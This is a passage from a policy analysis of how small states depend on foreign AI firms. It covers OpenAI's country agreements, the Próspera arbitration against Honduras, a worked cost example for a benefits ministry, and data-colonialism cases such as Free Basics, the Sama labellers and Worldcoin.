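The paper's evidence is mainly about how companies talk. It shows that NVIDIA and Aramco described their projects in similar ways, but many harmless companies also call their customers partners. NVIDIA lobbied the Japanese government to generate more electricity for AI. This was ordinary lobbying rather than steering, because Huang made the case in public and Japan could refuse.

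Yew and colleagues also acknowledge an important limit to the analogy. Oil companies signed contracts to extract a resource from the host's ground, whereas AI firms present themselves as bringing one. The paper argues in response that a company can appear only to give while taking things such as land, electricity and the data people produce by using its models.

The reply is reasonable up to a point, but the difference still changes the motive. Anglo-Iranian could not find another Abadan, so losing Iran was a disaster for it. An AI firm that loses one country usually loses a few per cent of its customers at most and can look for others, so it has less reason to risk a scandal over a single government. It still has some motive, because a seller can also profit from a friendly government. Berger and colleagues found that American sales rose in countries where the CIA had intervened. The oil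 comparison fits better when the host has something the firm cannot easily get elsewhere, such as very cheap power or a huge state contract.

The most useful part of the paper for a ministry may be a measure borrowed from Aramco. After nationalisation, the company began scoring its suppliers on how much they trained Saudis, did research in the kingdom and paid Saudi staff. Yew and colleagues suggest judging sovereign AI deals similarly, by separating training in one vendor's tools from skills that work with any vendor's. A ministry could ask whether its own staff can modify the model and move it to different machines without the supplier's help. If they can't, the state still depends on the supplier, even if the deal is described as sovereign.

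### Próspera, a concession that outlived its law

The old kind of concession still exists. In Honduras, where Zemurray's mercenaries landed in 1911, a company backed by technology investors runs a semi-autonomous zone called Próspera on the island of Roatán. According to Reuters' *Honduras top court declares self-governing ZEDE zones unconstitutional* (2024), it is one of a few such zones, known by their Spanish initials as ZEDEs. They had their own rules and taxes under 50-year concessions.

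After a coup removed President Manuel Zelaya in 2009, a new government tried to create the zones, but the Supreme Court struck down its first attempt. The Intercept (2024) recounts that a second law survived in 2013, after the constitution was amended and four new justices had joined the court. The American company behind the zone, Honduras Próspera Inc., was formed only in 2017, so it can hardly have steered the passage of that law. The company says Honduran officials approached one of its founders, Erick Brimen, in 2016 and courted him for months.

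Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants' Memorial* (2025), its main pleading in a case against the state, says the company develops land and sells "governance-as-a-service", in which residents pay it a fee for running the zone. The company says it has raised more than $166 million. IRTF Cleveland, an American human rights group, cites a New York Times report that put the total at about $120 million by 2024 and listed venture funds backed by Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Sam Altman among the investors. The link to AI is thin, because a fund's stake in Próspera gives OpenAI no rights in Honduras and the zone sells governance and land rather than AI models. Paul Romer, a Nobel-winning economist who once promoted new cities with their own rules, told Bloomberg Law for its article *Libertarian City Dream in Honduras Becomes $11 Billion Nightmare* that Próspera's developers were "living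 in this libertarian fantasy" of being free of government.

At first events followed Vernon's theory. After the company had sunk its money, voters elected Xiomara Castro, Zelaya's wife, who had campaigned against the zones. In April 2022 Congress repealed the law governing them, and on 20 September 2024 the Supreme Court declared their whole legal basis unconstitutional. The company says Castro's side had stacked the court. But the zones also owed their existence to a change of judges, so neither side can easily claim that the courts settled the matter without political influence.

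Honduras Próspera turned to arbitration, where a banana company might have backed an exiled general. The trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic lets American investors sue member governments before international arbitrators, and the company used it to take Honduras to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body. For years it sought almost $11 billion. *US Property Developer Now Seeking $1.6B From Honduras* (Simson, 2026) reported that the company has dropped that demand. It now wants its rights in the zone restored, along with compensation for losses up to that point, or else $1.63 billion, plus $1 million for moral damage. The $1.63 billion is nearly ten times what the company says it has raised, because the claim is based on what the project might have earned.

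Honduras has tried several ways to end the case. It withdrew from ICSID in 2024, but the case continued. It then argued that investors had to go through Honduran courts first, which the tribunal rejected in February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided—for Now*. Next it asked the arbitrators to decide some objections separately, including whether Próspera had been set up lawfully. They refused on 19 March, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026), and will hear the arguments about jurisdiction together with the main dispute. President Nasry Asfura, Castro's successor, had signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) reports that his government presented this as a way to attract investment, while civil society and Indigenous groups objected. Membership took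 effect on 16 August, according to Mason's *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (2026).

*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) reports that the zone's legal basis was still void in September 2026. Próspera still operates. It says on its website that trade treaties protect its right to do so and that 250 companies had incorporated there by December 2024. In May 2026 it was advertising a TEDx event and the zone's first chocolate (Próspera, 2026).

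Honduras consented to arbitration when it signed the treaty, the case is public, and arbitrators will decide it, so the suit is not in itself steering. But the prospect of a claim this size could make another government hesitate to change a law, and Vernon's theory gives too little weight to that effect. An investor with treaty rights can keep part of its bargaining power even after losing the asset. A foreign-owned data centre would probably count as an investment under many such treaties, just as a port does. Officials negotiating a data centre agreement should therefore check for clauses that freeze the law for decades or send disputes abroad. OpenAI's memorandum with Chile is non-binding, so it provides much less basis for a claim.

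### The East India Company comparison

The British East India Company, much older than any of these, went further and governed territory itself. William Dalrymple, a historian who has written four books on the company, argued in a New York Times opinion piece that American technology companies are gathering similar unchecked power. According to a summary of his case by Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, about 40 percent of British members of Parliament owned shares in the company, and roughly one in twenty sat on its board. Its army peaked at more than 200,000 soldiers, twice the size of Britain's own. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the British government took over the company's army and Indian possessions, and within two decades the company no longer existed. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations" if their governments have the nerve.

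He acknowledges that technology companies have no armies, though he thinks they are moving closer to the American army. In June 2025 the US Army made executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit. This is evidence of a close relationship with the home state, but holding a reserve commission is very different from commanding troops or ruling a province. The East India Company also taxed the people it governed, who could not switch to a competitor as an AI firm's foreign users mostly can.

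The larger omission is that the state that mastered the company was Britain, its home state, which acted because it feared losing India. Parliament could change the company's powers by law, and British courts had jurisdiction over its directors. Indian rulers had neither advantage, and several had already lost their territory to the company. After the company fell, the British Crown ruled India until 1947. Dalrymple's history is an encouraging precedent for the United States, but less encouraging for Chile or Honduras, because a home state that reins in a company may keep the company's power for itself.

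## Measuring how far a country depends on an AI firm

A government depends on an AI service if important work would stop without it and the government could not quickly replace it. An official can measure this for each service in four steps.

1. List the public functions that use the firm's models. The ministry's own contracts will miss some of them, because a contractor's software may send requests to OpenAI without the ministry knowing. Resellers can also make one supplier look like several. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that when Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June 2026, customers who reached them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time.

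2. Estimate the share of each function that runs on the service, meaning the share of the work that would stop without it. The number of officials with accounts is a poor substitute. If everyone in a ministry has ChatGPT but uses it only to polish emails, almost nothing would stop.

3. Estimate the time and cost of replacing the service, including the tender, new software, testing and retraining. Then compare that time with how long the public can wait.

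4. Name the people in the state who could carry out the replacement. If only the supplier's consultants understand how the system works, the ministry's estimate of the time is mostly a guess.

The best way to check these estimates is for the ministry to turn the service off for a day and see what stops working. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey recommend a similar exercise for security-critical work, with regular tests of switching from a foreign model to an open-weight one hosted domestically.

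### A worked example

Suppose a benefits ministry receives 20,000 claims a week. A foreign firm's model reads 16,000 of them and staff read the other 4,000. If the service stopped, staff could read another 4,000 by working overtime, leaving 12,000 unread each week. Families start to miss payments when a claim waits more than three weeks.

With one supplier, the ministry would need 12 weeks to run a tender, 10 to adapt its software, and 8 to test the new system and retrain staff. At 12,000 claims a week, it would have a backlog of 360,000 claims by the end of those 30 weeks.

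Now suppose a second firm's model already reads 4,000 of the 16,000 weekly claims. If the main supplier leaves, the second firm needs two weeks to take on the other 12,000. Overtime covers 4,000 of those each week, which leaves 8,000 unread, so the backlog reaches 16,000 after two weeks.

Alternatively, the ministry could keep one supplier and store an open-weight model on its own machines, with capacity to read 12,000 claims a week. The machines would cost $4 million, and staff and electricity would cost $1.5 million a year. The ministry's engineers would need a week to switch over, and staff would work overtime to handle the remaining claims until the ministry found a new supplier.

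| | One supplier | Two suppliers | One supplier plus an open-weight fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost over five years | None | $4 million | $11.5 million |
| Time until no more claims pile up | 30 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Cost of the switch itself | $6 million | $0.5 million | $0.2 million |
| Claims delayed | 360,000 | 16,000 | 12,000 |
| Who makes the switch | Outside contractors, after a tender | Ministry staff and the second supplier | The ministry's own engineers |

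If each delayed claim costs the ministry $50 in emergency payments and staff time, losing the service would cost it $24 million with one supplier, $1.3 million with two and $0.8 million with the open-weight fallback. The second supplier costs an extra $4 million and saves $22.7 million if the service stops, so it is worth buying if the chance of losing the service within five years is above about 18 percent (4 ÷ 22.7). The open-weight fallback saves slightly more but costs much more, so it is worth buying only if that chance is above about 50 percent.

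The numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on the $50. If delays cost the ministry nothing, even the second supplier pays for itself only when the chance is above 73 percent. The calculation also assumes that the second supplier stays. If both firms have the same home state and its government restricts both, the ministry must again wait months, even with two suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different home states, and an open-weight fallback.

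A fallback for a whole government would cost far more than one for a single office. Domestic infrastructure for running models for government and critical services is estimated to cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A government would need suitable hardware as well as a copy of the model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the large open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. Reading benefit forms probably needs a much smaller model, which is another reason to measure each function separately.

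### Compute, training costs and expertise

The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier models and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski take both figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts.

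These figures show that a small state cannot realistically train a frontier model alone. But they don't measure how much a country depends on OpenAI, because they are the same whether its ministries run on ChatGPT or use no AI. They also overstate how hard it is to replace a service that doesn't need the newest model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a developer could spend less than $10 million in 2026 to reproduce a model that cost tens of millions to train in 2023. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language also costs less than $10 million.

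A shortage of experts may limit a country more than a shortage of money. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite a 2023 estimate that 42 percent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. They argue that organisations in poorer countries struggle to keep such people because big technology companies pay more and have better resources. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national capacity to test models and train people to operate them would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. A small state may find that sum harder to justify than spending on a data centre, because it pays mostly for salaries and produces no visible facility.

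Okolo and Raji also report, based on 2024 figures, that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access. Few people in these countries can depend directly on a foreign chatbot, but those without internet access can still lose a pension payment if the ministry's system depends on one.

An official can learn more from a head count than from national statistics. For each agreement, the official should count how many people on the state's side can read the technical terms, test the service and move the work elsewhere, and how many specialists the firm assigns to the same project. In Chile, the science ministry that will meet OpenAI's representatives every month has been losing senior staff. CNN Chile reports that the ministry's undersecretary, Carolina Rossi, resigned in November 2026 after weeks of disagreement with the minister over dismissals. Her predecessor had left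 in May, also after disagreements with the minister. The government's spokesman said the ministry had not worked as expected, according to GDA. The minister says the foreign ministry also reviewed the memorandum and authorised it, but reviewing a three-page text takes much less expertise than running the projects that may follow.

### Why a firm's revenue is not comparable with a country's GDP

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, the firm would take in $68 billion a year, nearly twice El Salvador's GDP. People often use comparisons like this to suggest that a company is more powerful than a country.

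GDP counts the value that an economy adds, whereas revenue counts everything customers pay, including money the firm passes on to its suppliers. If a ministry pays an AI firm $100 and the firm spends $70 of it on another company's data centres, the firm has added only $30 of value. Computing is a large cost for Anthropic, and its operating costs that quarter exceeded its revenue by $567 million. The firm therefore could not freely spend the $17 billion on influencing anyone.

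Revenue is also a poor guide to how much influence a firm could buy, because a much smaller company could have afforded ITT's payments in Chile. A government also has powers that GDP does not measure, such as making laws and collecting taxes.

Two other ratios are more useful. The first is the share of the firm's revenue that comes from the host state, which shows how much the firm would lose by leaving. If El Salvador provided $7 million of the $68 billion, Anthropic would lose about 0.01 percent of its sales. The second is the cost of replacing the service as a share of the ministry's budget. The $6 million in the worked example might be trivial for a ministry that spends $3 billion a year but impossible for one that spends $20 million. A host state is weakest when the first ratio is low and the second is high.

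### What the agreements promise

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments. It offered to help partner countries build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to their citizens' needs, and set up start-up funds with both local and OpenAI capital. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. OpenAI planned to begin with ten projects. Agreements since then have covered different parts of this offer, so membership of the programme is a poor measure of how far a country depends on OpenAI.

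Chile's non-binding memorandum promises the least. It leaves the uses, resources and conditions of access to later agreements, so for now an official can complete only the first of the four steps, and only by listing functions the two sides might choose. The Comptroller General requested information about the memorandum within ten working days, according to 24 Horas' *Contraloría oficia a Lincolao por acuerdo con OpenAI y pide antecedentes* (2026), so the deadline fell in early December.

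The minister, Ximena Lincolao, answers critics of dependence by saying that Chile works with several partners and wants to keep what it develops. She cites an agreement that will give 185 Chilean startups access to technology from ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. This is sensible, but the number of partners matters less than how many of them could do the same job. If civil servants use ChatGPT to draft documents, a company that generates speech cannot replace it.

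OpenAI has committed more than S$300 million of its own money to Singapore's AI industry, according to *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026), a press release from the country's digital ministry (MDDI). Under Vernon's theory, the money OpenAI has already spent on offices and research there should give Singapore some bargaining power. Chile has no such hold on OpenAI, although it can walk away easily. Singapore's officials would need to know how much of the S$300 million OpenAI has spent, and how much of that went to things it could not take elsewhere.

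Argentina's case shows why the source of the money matters. In October 2025 its government announced a $25 billion AI data centre in Patagonia with OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy. But OpenAI had signed only a letter of intent and did not plan to spend anything, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *OpenAI inks 'intent' but holds back cash* (2025). Counting the $25 billion as OpenAI's investment would overstate both what the firm could lose in Argentina and what it had done for the country.

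OpenAI and its partners, including the Emirati firm G42, plan to build the Abu Dhabi cluster, and the United Arab Emirates will invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI expected the cluster's first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. To measure dependence, an official would need to know how much of the computing power Emirati ministries may use and whether they could run other firms' models on it. Constantin reports that Abu Dhabi signed four more deals with OpenAI in November 2026, covering permits and investments, which makes these questions more important.

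Norway could depend on OpenAI in a different way. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would buy computing capacity from a data centre that the companies Nscale and Aker planned to build near Narvik. In such an arrangement, the host state's companies depend on the AI firm as a customer, so they need to know how long it has agreed to keep buying and who else would rent the machines.

Two of the agreements put AI into schools. OpenAI and Estonia's government announced in 2025 that tenth and eleventh graders would be the first to get ChatGPT's education version. In a larger plan for El Salvador, xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, promised to deploy its chatbot Grok in more than 5,000 public schools over two years, reaching more than one million students. President Nayib Bukele announced the partnership the same day, according to the Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI*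 (2025).

If the chatbot disappeared, a pupil who used it for extra practice could go back to a textbook, but a school that had replaced its remedial teachers with it could not rehire them in a week. To judge the risk in either country, an official would need to see the contracts, especially the terms on the price after the initial period and on moving pupils' records to another system.

El Salvador has another AI programme in its schools. A reform supported by the World Bank introduced virtual tutors in ten schools in 2024 and is expanding them to 1,000, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). An investigator should not count these schools as evidence that Grok has spread. If the tutors run on a different model, they might serve as a fallback for Grok.

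The country's procurement rules could also affect its dependence. Alegria (2026), in *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador*, reports that special rules from September 2026 allow the state to award AI project contracts directly. This could make it quicker to replace a supplier that leaves. In the worked example, skipping the 12-week tender would cut the delay from 30 weeks to 18. But without tenders, officials learn less about which other firms could do the work, and outsiders are less able to see why the government chose a particular supplier.

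### Added capacity and the AI Playbook for Small States

The best argument for these agreements is that many small states would otherwise have no comparable service. Suppose the benefits ministry could read only 8,000 claims a week before it bought the AI service. If it loses the service but still has the same staff, it goes back to 8,000. That would be painful, but the ministry would be no worse off than if it had never signed, and families would have had years of faster payments. It ends up worse off only if it has dismissed the staff who knew how to read claims or taken on duties it cannot perform without the model. A ministry can therefore use the service and still limit its dependence by keeping enough people who can do the essential work by hand.

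Supporters of the deals in Singapore and Chile make a similar case. In a statement OpenAI published, Chng Kai Fong, a senior official in Singapore's digital ministry, describes the partnership as a way to develop the country's AI capabilities and secure good jobs. Patricio Cofré, who leads AI work at the consultancy EY in Chile, told El Mercurio that trained officials could simplify public services if the state sets clear rules on data and measures the results. Both have reasons to favour such projects, but their argument is plausible. Woodward and Rogoyski, who worry a great deal about foreign control, cite the Tony Blair Institute's view that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use available AI, rather than by failing to build their own.

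States can also bargain together. Singapore and Rwanda presented the *AI Playbook for Small States* at the United Nations in September 2024. They developed it through the Forum of Small States, a group of 108 countries, most with fewer than 10 million people. According to Yew and colleagues, the guide advises small states to seek sovereignty through coalitions that pool their demand and talent.

A firm has more to lose when countries combine their demand. If twenty countries each provide 0.1 percent of a firm's revenue, none of them matters much to it, but a joint contract would put 2 percent at stake. The coalition could use this leverage to ask for notice before a withdrawal and help with moving to another supplier. Combining talent could help with the fourth step, because one regional team could learn to move a benefits system between models and then do it for each member.

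Pooling is risky, however, if all twenty countries buy the same service, because they could all lose it on the same day. A shared set of backup machines would cover one country's outage but not twenty at once. A coalition that wants to reduce its members' dependence should therefore avoid moving everyone to one supplier, even if that supplier offers the biggest discount.

Latam-GPT, the regional model that Chile launched, shows what pooling can achieve on a small budget. Its developers built it for $550,000, mostly from a regional development bank and the Chilean AI centre that leads the project, according to Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT*. Public institutions can use it for free. The first version still relied on Amazon's cloud, but the developers plan to train later versions on a supercomputer in northern Chile. Its budget is too small for it to compete with the leading models, but it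 could be a useful fallback for routine work in Spanish or Portuguese. A ministry could test this by giving it a week's worth of old claims and counting how many it reads correctly.

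## Testing the charge of digital and data colonialism

Measuring how far a ministry depends on one supplier does not show whether the country's wider exchange with foreign technology companies is fair. Several scholars and journalists argue that this exchange is unfair enough to count as colonialism. They make claims about political power, money and work, but only some of these claims would help an investigator who suspects steering.

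### What the critics mean by colonialism

Michael Kwet's *Digital colonialism* defines the term as using digital technology to dominate another country's politics, economy and society. He thinks this domination comes from controlling software, hardware and network connections. Free software once gave poorer countries a way around this control, but he argues that cloud services removed it because the programs now run on the company's computers. His main example is South Africa, where Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products.

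Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, are more concerned with what companies take. Historic colonialism took land and natural resources, and they argue that companies now appropriate human life itself by organising work, travel and friendship to constantly produce data for profit. They use "colonialism" to mean both the dispossession of resources and the process by which people come to accept it as normal, and they say this is not a metaphor. On this definition, a user in Chicago can be a subject of data colonialism as much as one in Nairobi.

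Other writers concentrate on poorer countries or on AI companies. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane wrote about the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarises this as companies deploying systems developed elsewhere without addressing local needs. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) explains that she thinks the motives resemble those of historical colonialism, but that corporations now take the lead. Also in 2020, Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argued that AI can extend power relations that began under colonial rule. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI and its rivals to empires that claim other people's resources, rely on cheap labour and justify both with a promise of progress.

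These arguments contain four claims that evidence could support or refute.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign firms own the infrastructure | Public services run on foreign systems and cannot move | Local or rival systems can do the same work |
| Foreign firms keep the profit | Little of the revenue reaches local workers, suppliers or the tax office | Much of it stays in the country |
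| Poorer countries do the low-paid work | Workers get a small part of what the client pays and cannot enforce their rights | Pay is good by local standards and courts protect workers |
| Foreign firms set the rules | The government changes laws at a firm's request or cannot enforce them | Regulators and courts stop the firm |

### Free Basics in India

Free Basics gave mobile users free access to Facebook and some other websites, while the rest of the internet still cost money. Facebook launched the service in India in 2015 with a local mobile operator, Reliance Communications. Facebook set the conditions for websites that wanted to join, so critics feared that people who could not afford data would see only the websites Facebook allowed.

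Late that year, India's telecoms regulator asked the public whether operators should be able to charge different prices for different websites. Facebook advertised heavily and prompted its users to send the regulator a pre-written message supporting Free Basics. More than a million did so, but the regulator complained that the message did not answer its questions. On 8 February 2016 the regulator banned such pricing, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days. Kwet (2019), in *Digital colonialism is threatening the Global South*, also notes that Facebook was forced to cancel the service.

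Facebook's campaign was open lobbying, because everyone could see who had organised it and the regulator was free to refuse. But it showed that Facebook, unlike United Fruit, could ask millions of citizens to pressure their own government through a product they used every day. If each message had been worded differently and come from a private email address, the regulator might have mistaken the campaign for spontaneous support.

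India's ban on Free Basics is good evidence that Facebook did not set the rules there, but India had hundreds of millions of potential customers to bargain with. Facebook continued to offer Free Basics in smaller countries, and India's refusal does not show that they could have refused as easily. The ban also harmed Indians who would have used the free websites and could not afford anything more.

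### Data workers in Nairobi

AI models learn partly from examples that people have labelled. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, hired Kenyans to label violent and sexual text so that OpenAI could build a filter for it. Sama also provided most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023).

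In January 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour for Sama, while the labellers took home between $1.32 and $2, or about 11 to 16 percent of that. This supports the claim about low-paid work, although Sama also had to pay for managers, offices and taxes from the rest. The contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, far too little to have given OpenAI power over Kenya's government.

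Most of the lawsuits concern Facebook's moderators rather than OpenAI's labellers. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya ruled that Facebook was the moderators' "true employer", according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the workers. Facebook's parent company, Meta, argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it but lost on appeal in September 2024, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. The moderators in that case were seeking $1.6 billion. In April 2026 the labour court ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Another 30 are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

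These rulings show that Kenyan courts can hold a foreign company responsible, but the jobs at Sama are gone. Sama planned to lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after its contract with Meta ended (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In November it told creditors that it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Sama has an obvious reason to blame the lawsuits, and losing Meta's business may have mattered more.

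Kenya's president, William Ruto, also discussed the dispute at a public meeting in December 2024. He said that Sama had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble", according to TIME. He told the audience that the government had changed the law so that nobody could take outsourcing companies to court again, but the change was still a bill. Its sponsor, the Senate majority leader, described it as a collection of "laws which the industry is asking us to review", Kenyans.co.ke reported.

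The bill may not do what Ruto promised. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* describes almost the opposite, while other Kenyan coverage described a shield for technology companies. Both accounts could be right if the bill moves liability from the foreign client to the local contractor. Moderators who won a judgment could then collect from a company like Sama, which may have no money left, but not from Meta.

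Tech workers challenged the bill in court after the Senate passed it. According to Nderi (2025), in *Kenya*, their petition alleges that the bill resulted from intense lobbying by big technology companies and their local contractors. The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* reports that Ruto himself said Sama came to him for protection after the lawsuits. If so, a company that was considering leaving the country privately asked its president to change the law, which is closer to steering than anything Facebook did in India.

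But the evidence is inconclusive. A company is entitled to ask for a better law and to move to a cheaper country. The request would amount to steering if Sama had secretly offered to stay in return for the bill, or if Kenya had been unable to refuse. Kenya probably could have refused, since losing a thousand or so jobs would hurt Nairobi but not cause a national crisis. The government also had its own reasons. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that it has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. Ruto was talking about Sama, so his remarks do not show that Meta or OpenAI asked him for anything.

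### Worldcoin's iris scans

Worldcoin is a project to give people a digital identity based on an iris scan. Sam Altman co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, which is separate from OpenAI. In 2023 its operators set up scanning devices called Orbs in busy Kenyan shopping areas and offered people cryptocurrency worth about $50. They scanned more than 350,000 people before the state stepped in, according to Techweez (2026).

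Kenya's data protection commissioner had told the company to restrict its processing, but it carried on. The government suspended the project in August 2023, and a parliamentary committee investigated it. On 5 May 2025, the High Court of Kenya found in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2025) that the company and its partners had broken the law by failing to properly assess the privacy risks, sending the data abroad without showing that it would be protected there, and using the Orb without the required approval. The judge also ruled that people's consent was invalid, partly because the company was "luring desperate and poor Kenyans with cryptocurrency tokens". She gave the company seven days to erase the data under the commissioner's supervision.

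The data was on servers in Germany, so Kenyan officials had to travel there to oversee the deletion, according to Nation. In January 2026 the commissioner's office publicly confirmed that the company had deleted all the biometric data (Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*). Kenya eventually enforced its rules, but only after the company had spent months collecting data and had held it abroad for about two years. The case also depended on five civil society groups that were willing to sue.

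Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska (2026), in *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty*, describe a deliberate strategy of growing quickly and lobbying for favourable rules while the law is unclear. They find that Worldcoin lobbied the executive and partly succeeded in exploiting the uncertainty, until opposition closed the project. Ignoring a regulator is unlawful, but it isn't steering, because it doesn't change what the government decides. Lobbying the executive could be steering. An investigator would want to know why Kenyan police closed their investigation of Worldcoin without charges in June 2024, eleven months before the court ruled against it. There may be an innocent explanation, and the timing alone is not evidence that the company influenced the police.

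### Objections and replies

Data differs from land and minerals because a company can copy it without depriving anyone of it. Couldry and Mejias partly accept this point. They reject the comparison with oil because data does not exist until someone arranges people's lives to collect it, and they worry instead about the loss of autonomy. This answers the objection, but a loss of autonomy is much harder to measure than a loss of minerals. Worldcoin's scanning of Kenyans' irises is a more concrete example of how copying data can harm people who keep the original. If someone steals an iris scan, the person scanned cannot replace it as they would a stolen password.

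A second difficulty is that people and governments choose these services. *From Distorted Mirrors to Sovereign Reflections* (2026) replies that the average user cannot meaningfully refuse the systems needed for banking, job applications and healthcare. That is true of some services but not of Worldcoin, which nobody needed. The High Court's reasoning fits Worldcoin better, because a person short of money may accept $50 without understanding the risk. Sama's workers also chose their jobs, presumably because their other options were worse. Their wage may still have been unfair, but closing the office could leave them poorer. Kwet himself reports that Google was competing with Microsoft for South African school contracts, which suggests that the provincial governments had some choice.

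Critics of the literature also complain that it stretches "colonialism" to cover trade without force. Goel (2021), in *The global digital divide is reminiscent of colonialism*, replies that the digital version needs no armies, only a dominant technology company, a government that pushes for free trade in digital services, and an international organisation that puts corporate interests first. These can produce bad rules for poor countries, but a definition that covers both a trade agreement and the Belgian troops in Katanga gives an official no way to tell them apart. The word may help describe a long history of inequality, but it does little to show whether a particular company has interfered with a government.

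Finally, Chinese and domestic organisations do many of the same things. This fits the account of Couldry and Mejias, which includes Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, but it is a bigger problem for Kwet, who describes an American empire. He replies that Chinese technology companies are dominant mostly inside China, and cites a study of the world's largest listed companies in which American firms took 76 percent of profits in software and IT services and Chinese firms 10 percent. These figures predate the spread of Chinese open-weight models, and a share of profits does not show political control.

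The clearest domestic example is Kenya's own government, which introduced a national biometric identity scheme before Worldcoin arrived. In 2021, a court found that the government had skipped the required privacy assessment. Kenyans can therefore suffer the same violation from their own state, but the remedy differs because Kenyan officials can inspect a Kenyan ministry's servers without travelling to Germany.

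### Unfair exchange and political steering

The claims about profit and low-paid work mostly describe unfair exchange, which is separate from political interference. OpenAI could have paid Sama's labellers $2 an hour without ever speaking to a Kenyan politician, and paying them ten times as much would not have prevented it from lobbying Ruto in secret. Low pay gives a company a motive to resist labour laws, but most employers have that motive.

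Owning infrastructure can affect a company's capacity to steer a government. Microsoft's position in South African schools would matter politically if the company could threaten to withdraw its software and the provinces had no time to replace it. Kwet also says that Microsoft tried to stop African governments from using the free operating system Linux. To judge whether that was steering, one would need to know what Microsoft offered or threatened, and whether the public could see it.

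The claim about who sets the rules is the most relevant to steering, but it covers several different things. Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Baidu set standards that other countries have to follow. Png describes a "paradox of participation", in which poorer countries take part in AI governance but have no say over resources or priorities. A government can lose influence in either way without any company steering it. Some rules also come from other governments, as when countries copy the European Union's AI law. By July 2025, about thirteen African countries had their own AI strategies or draft policies, although most of these were not binding.

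Of the evidence here, Kenya's outsourcing bill most deserves to be investigated for steering. The records to ask for are any letters between Sama and the president's office, any minutes of their meetings, the industry submissions to the trade ministry, and the drafts of the liability clause. They could show who wrote the clause and whether Sama made staying in Kenya conditional on it.

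## Checking whether the home government stands behind the firm

Kenya could probably have refused Sama's request for a friendlier outsourcing law, but refusing would have been harder if the US government had also threatened a tariff on Kenyan clothing. Backing from a firm's home government puts more pressure on the host country to agree, because a government can impose penalties that no company can.

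In the extractive era, home governments sometimes backed firms with coups and covert action. Today their backing usually takes one of five forms, most of them at least partly public.

| Form of backing | What the host may lose by refusing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tariff threat | Export sales in unrelated industries | Canada, June 2025 |
| Trade investigation | Months of uncertainty, then possibly tariffs | Brazil, July 2025, covering digital trade and electronic payments |
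| Visa ban | Access to the United States for named people | Five Europeans, December 2025 |
| Diplomatic pressure | Goodwill in other negotiations | US lobbying against data-localisation laws, 2026 |
| Export promotion | Loans, chips or attention it would otherwise get | The US programme behind OpenAI's agreement with Chile |

Export promotion differs from the other four because it mainly rewards a host government for agreeing. It can still become a threat if the home government later makes the loans or chips conditional on something else.

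### Canada's digital services tax

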